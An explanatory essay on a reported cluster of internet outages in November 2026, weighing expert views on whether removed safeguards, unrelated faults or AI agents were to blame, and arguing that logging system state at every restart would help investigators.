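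*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes a few days in November 2026 when outages gave Americans trouble with bank accounts, flights and email. The website Downdetector received nearly six million problem reports in a week, the most in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Some people online blamed AI agents, and the homeland security secretary suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people see patterns whether or not they exist.

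David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, attributed the outages to companies removing tests, cross-checks and safeguards to work faster and more cheaply. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said that the incidents had very little in common. Both could be right, since unrelated faults can do more damage when there are fewer safeguards. Testing Woods's explanation would require data on how many checks the companies had removed and whether companies that kept theirs had fewer outages.

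Microsoft's incident that week resembles resonance. The company cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity, which together overwhelmed its servers as they tried to recover. If the bug had done no harm for months, the change in traffic or capacity presumably triggered the failure. But the bug was still a defect, and without figures nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether traffic and capacity were within their normal ranges or whether either alone would have been enough.

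"No one notices when things go right", Fong-Jones told Walker, but investigators need that missing information. A company with a repair agent could record the state of the whole system at every restart, including those that cause no trouble. If 200 earlier restarts with the connection pool above 85% had caused no problems, the pool level would be a poor explanation for the next failure. If 30 of them had caused brief slowdowns that nobody reported, the company would have evidence, before its first serious outage, that restarting with the pool above 85% is dangerous.
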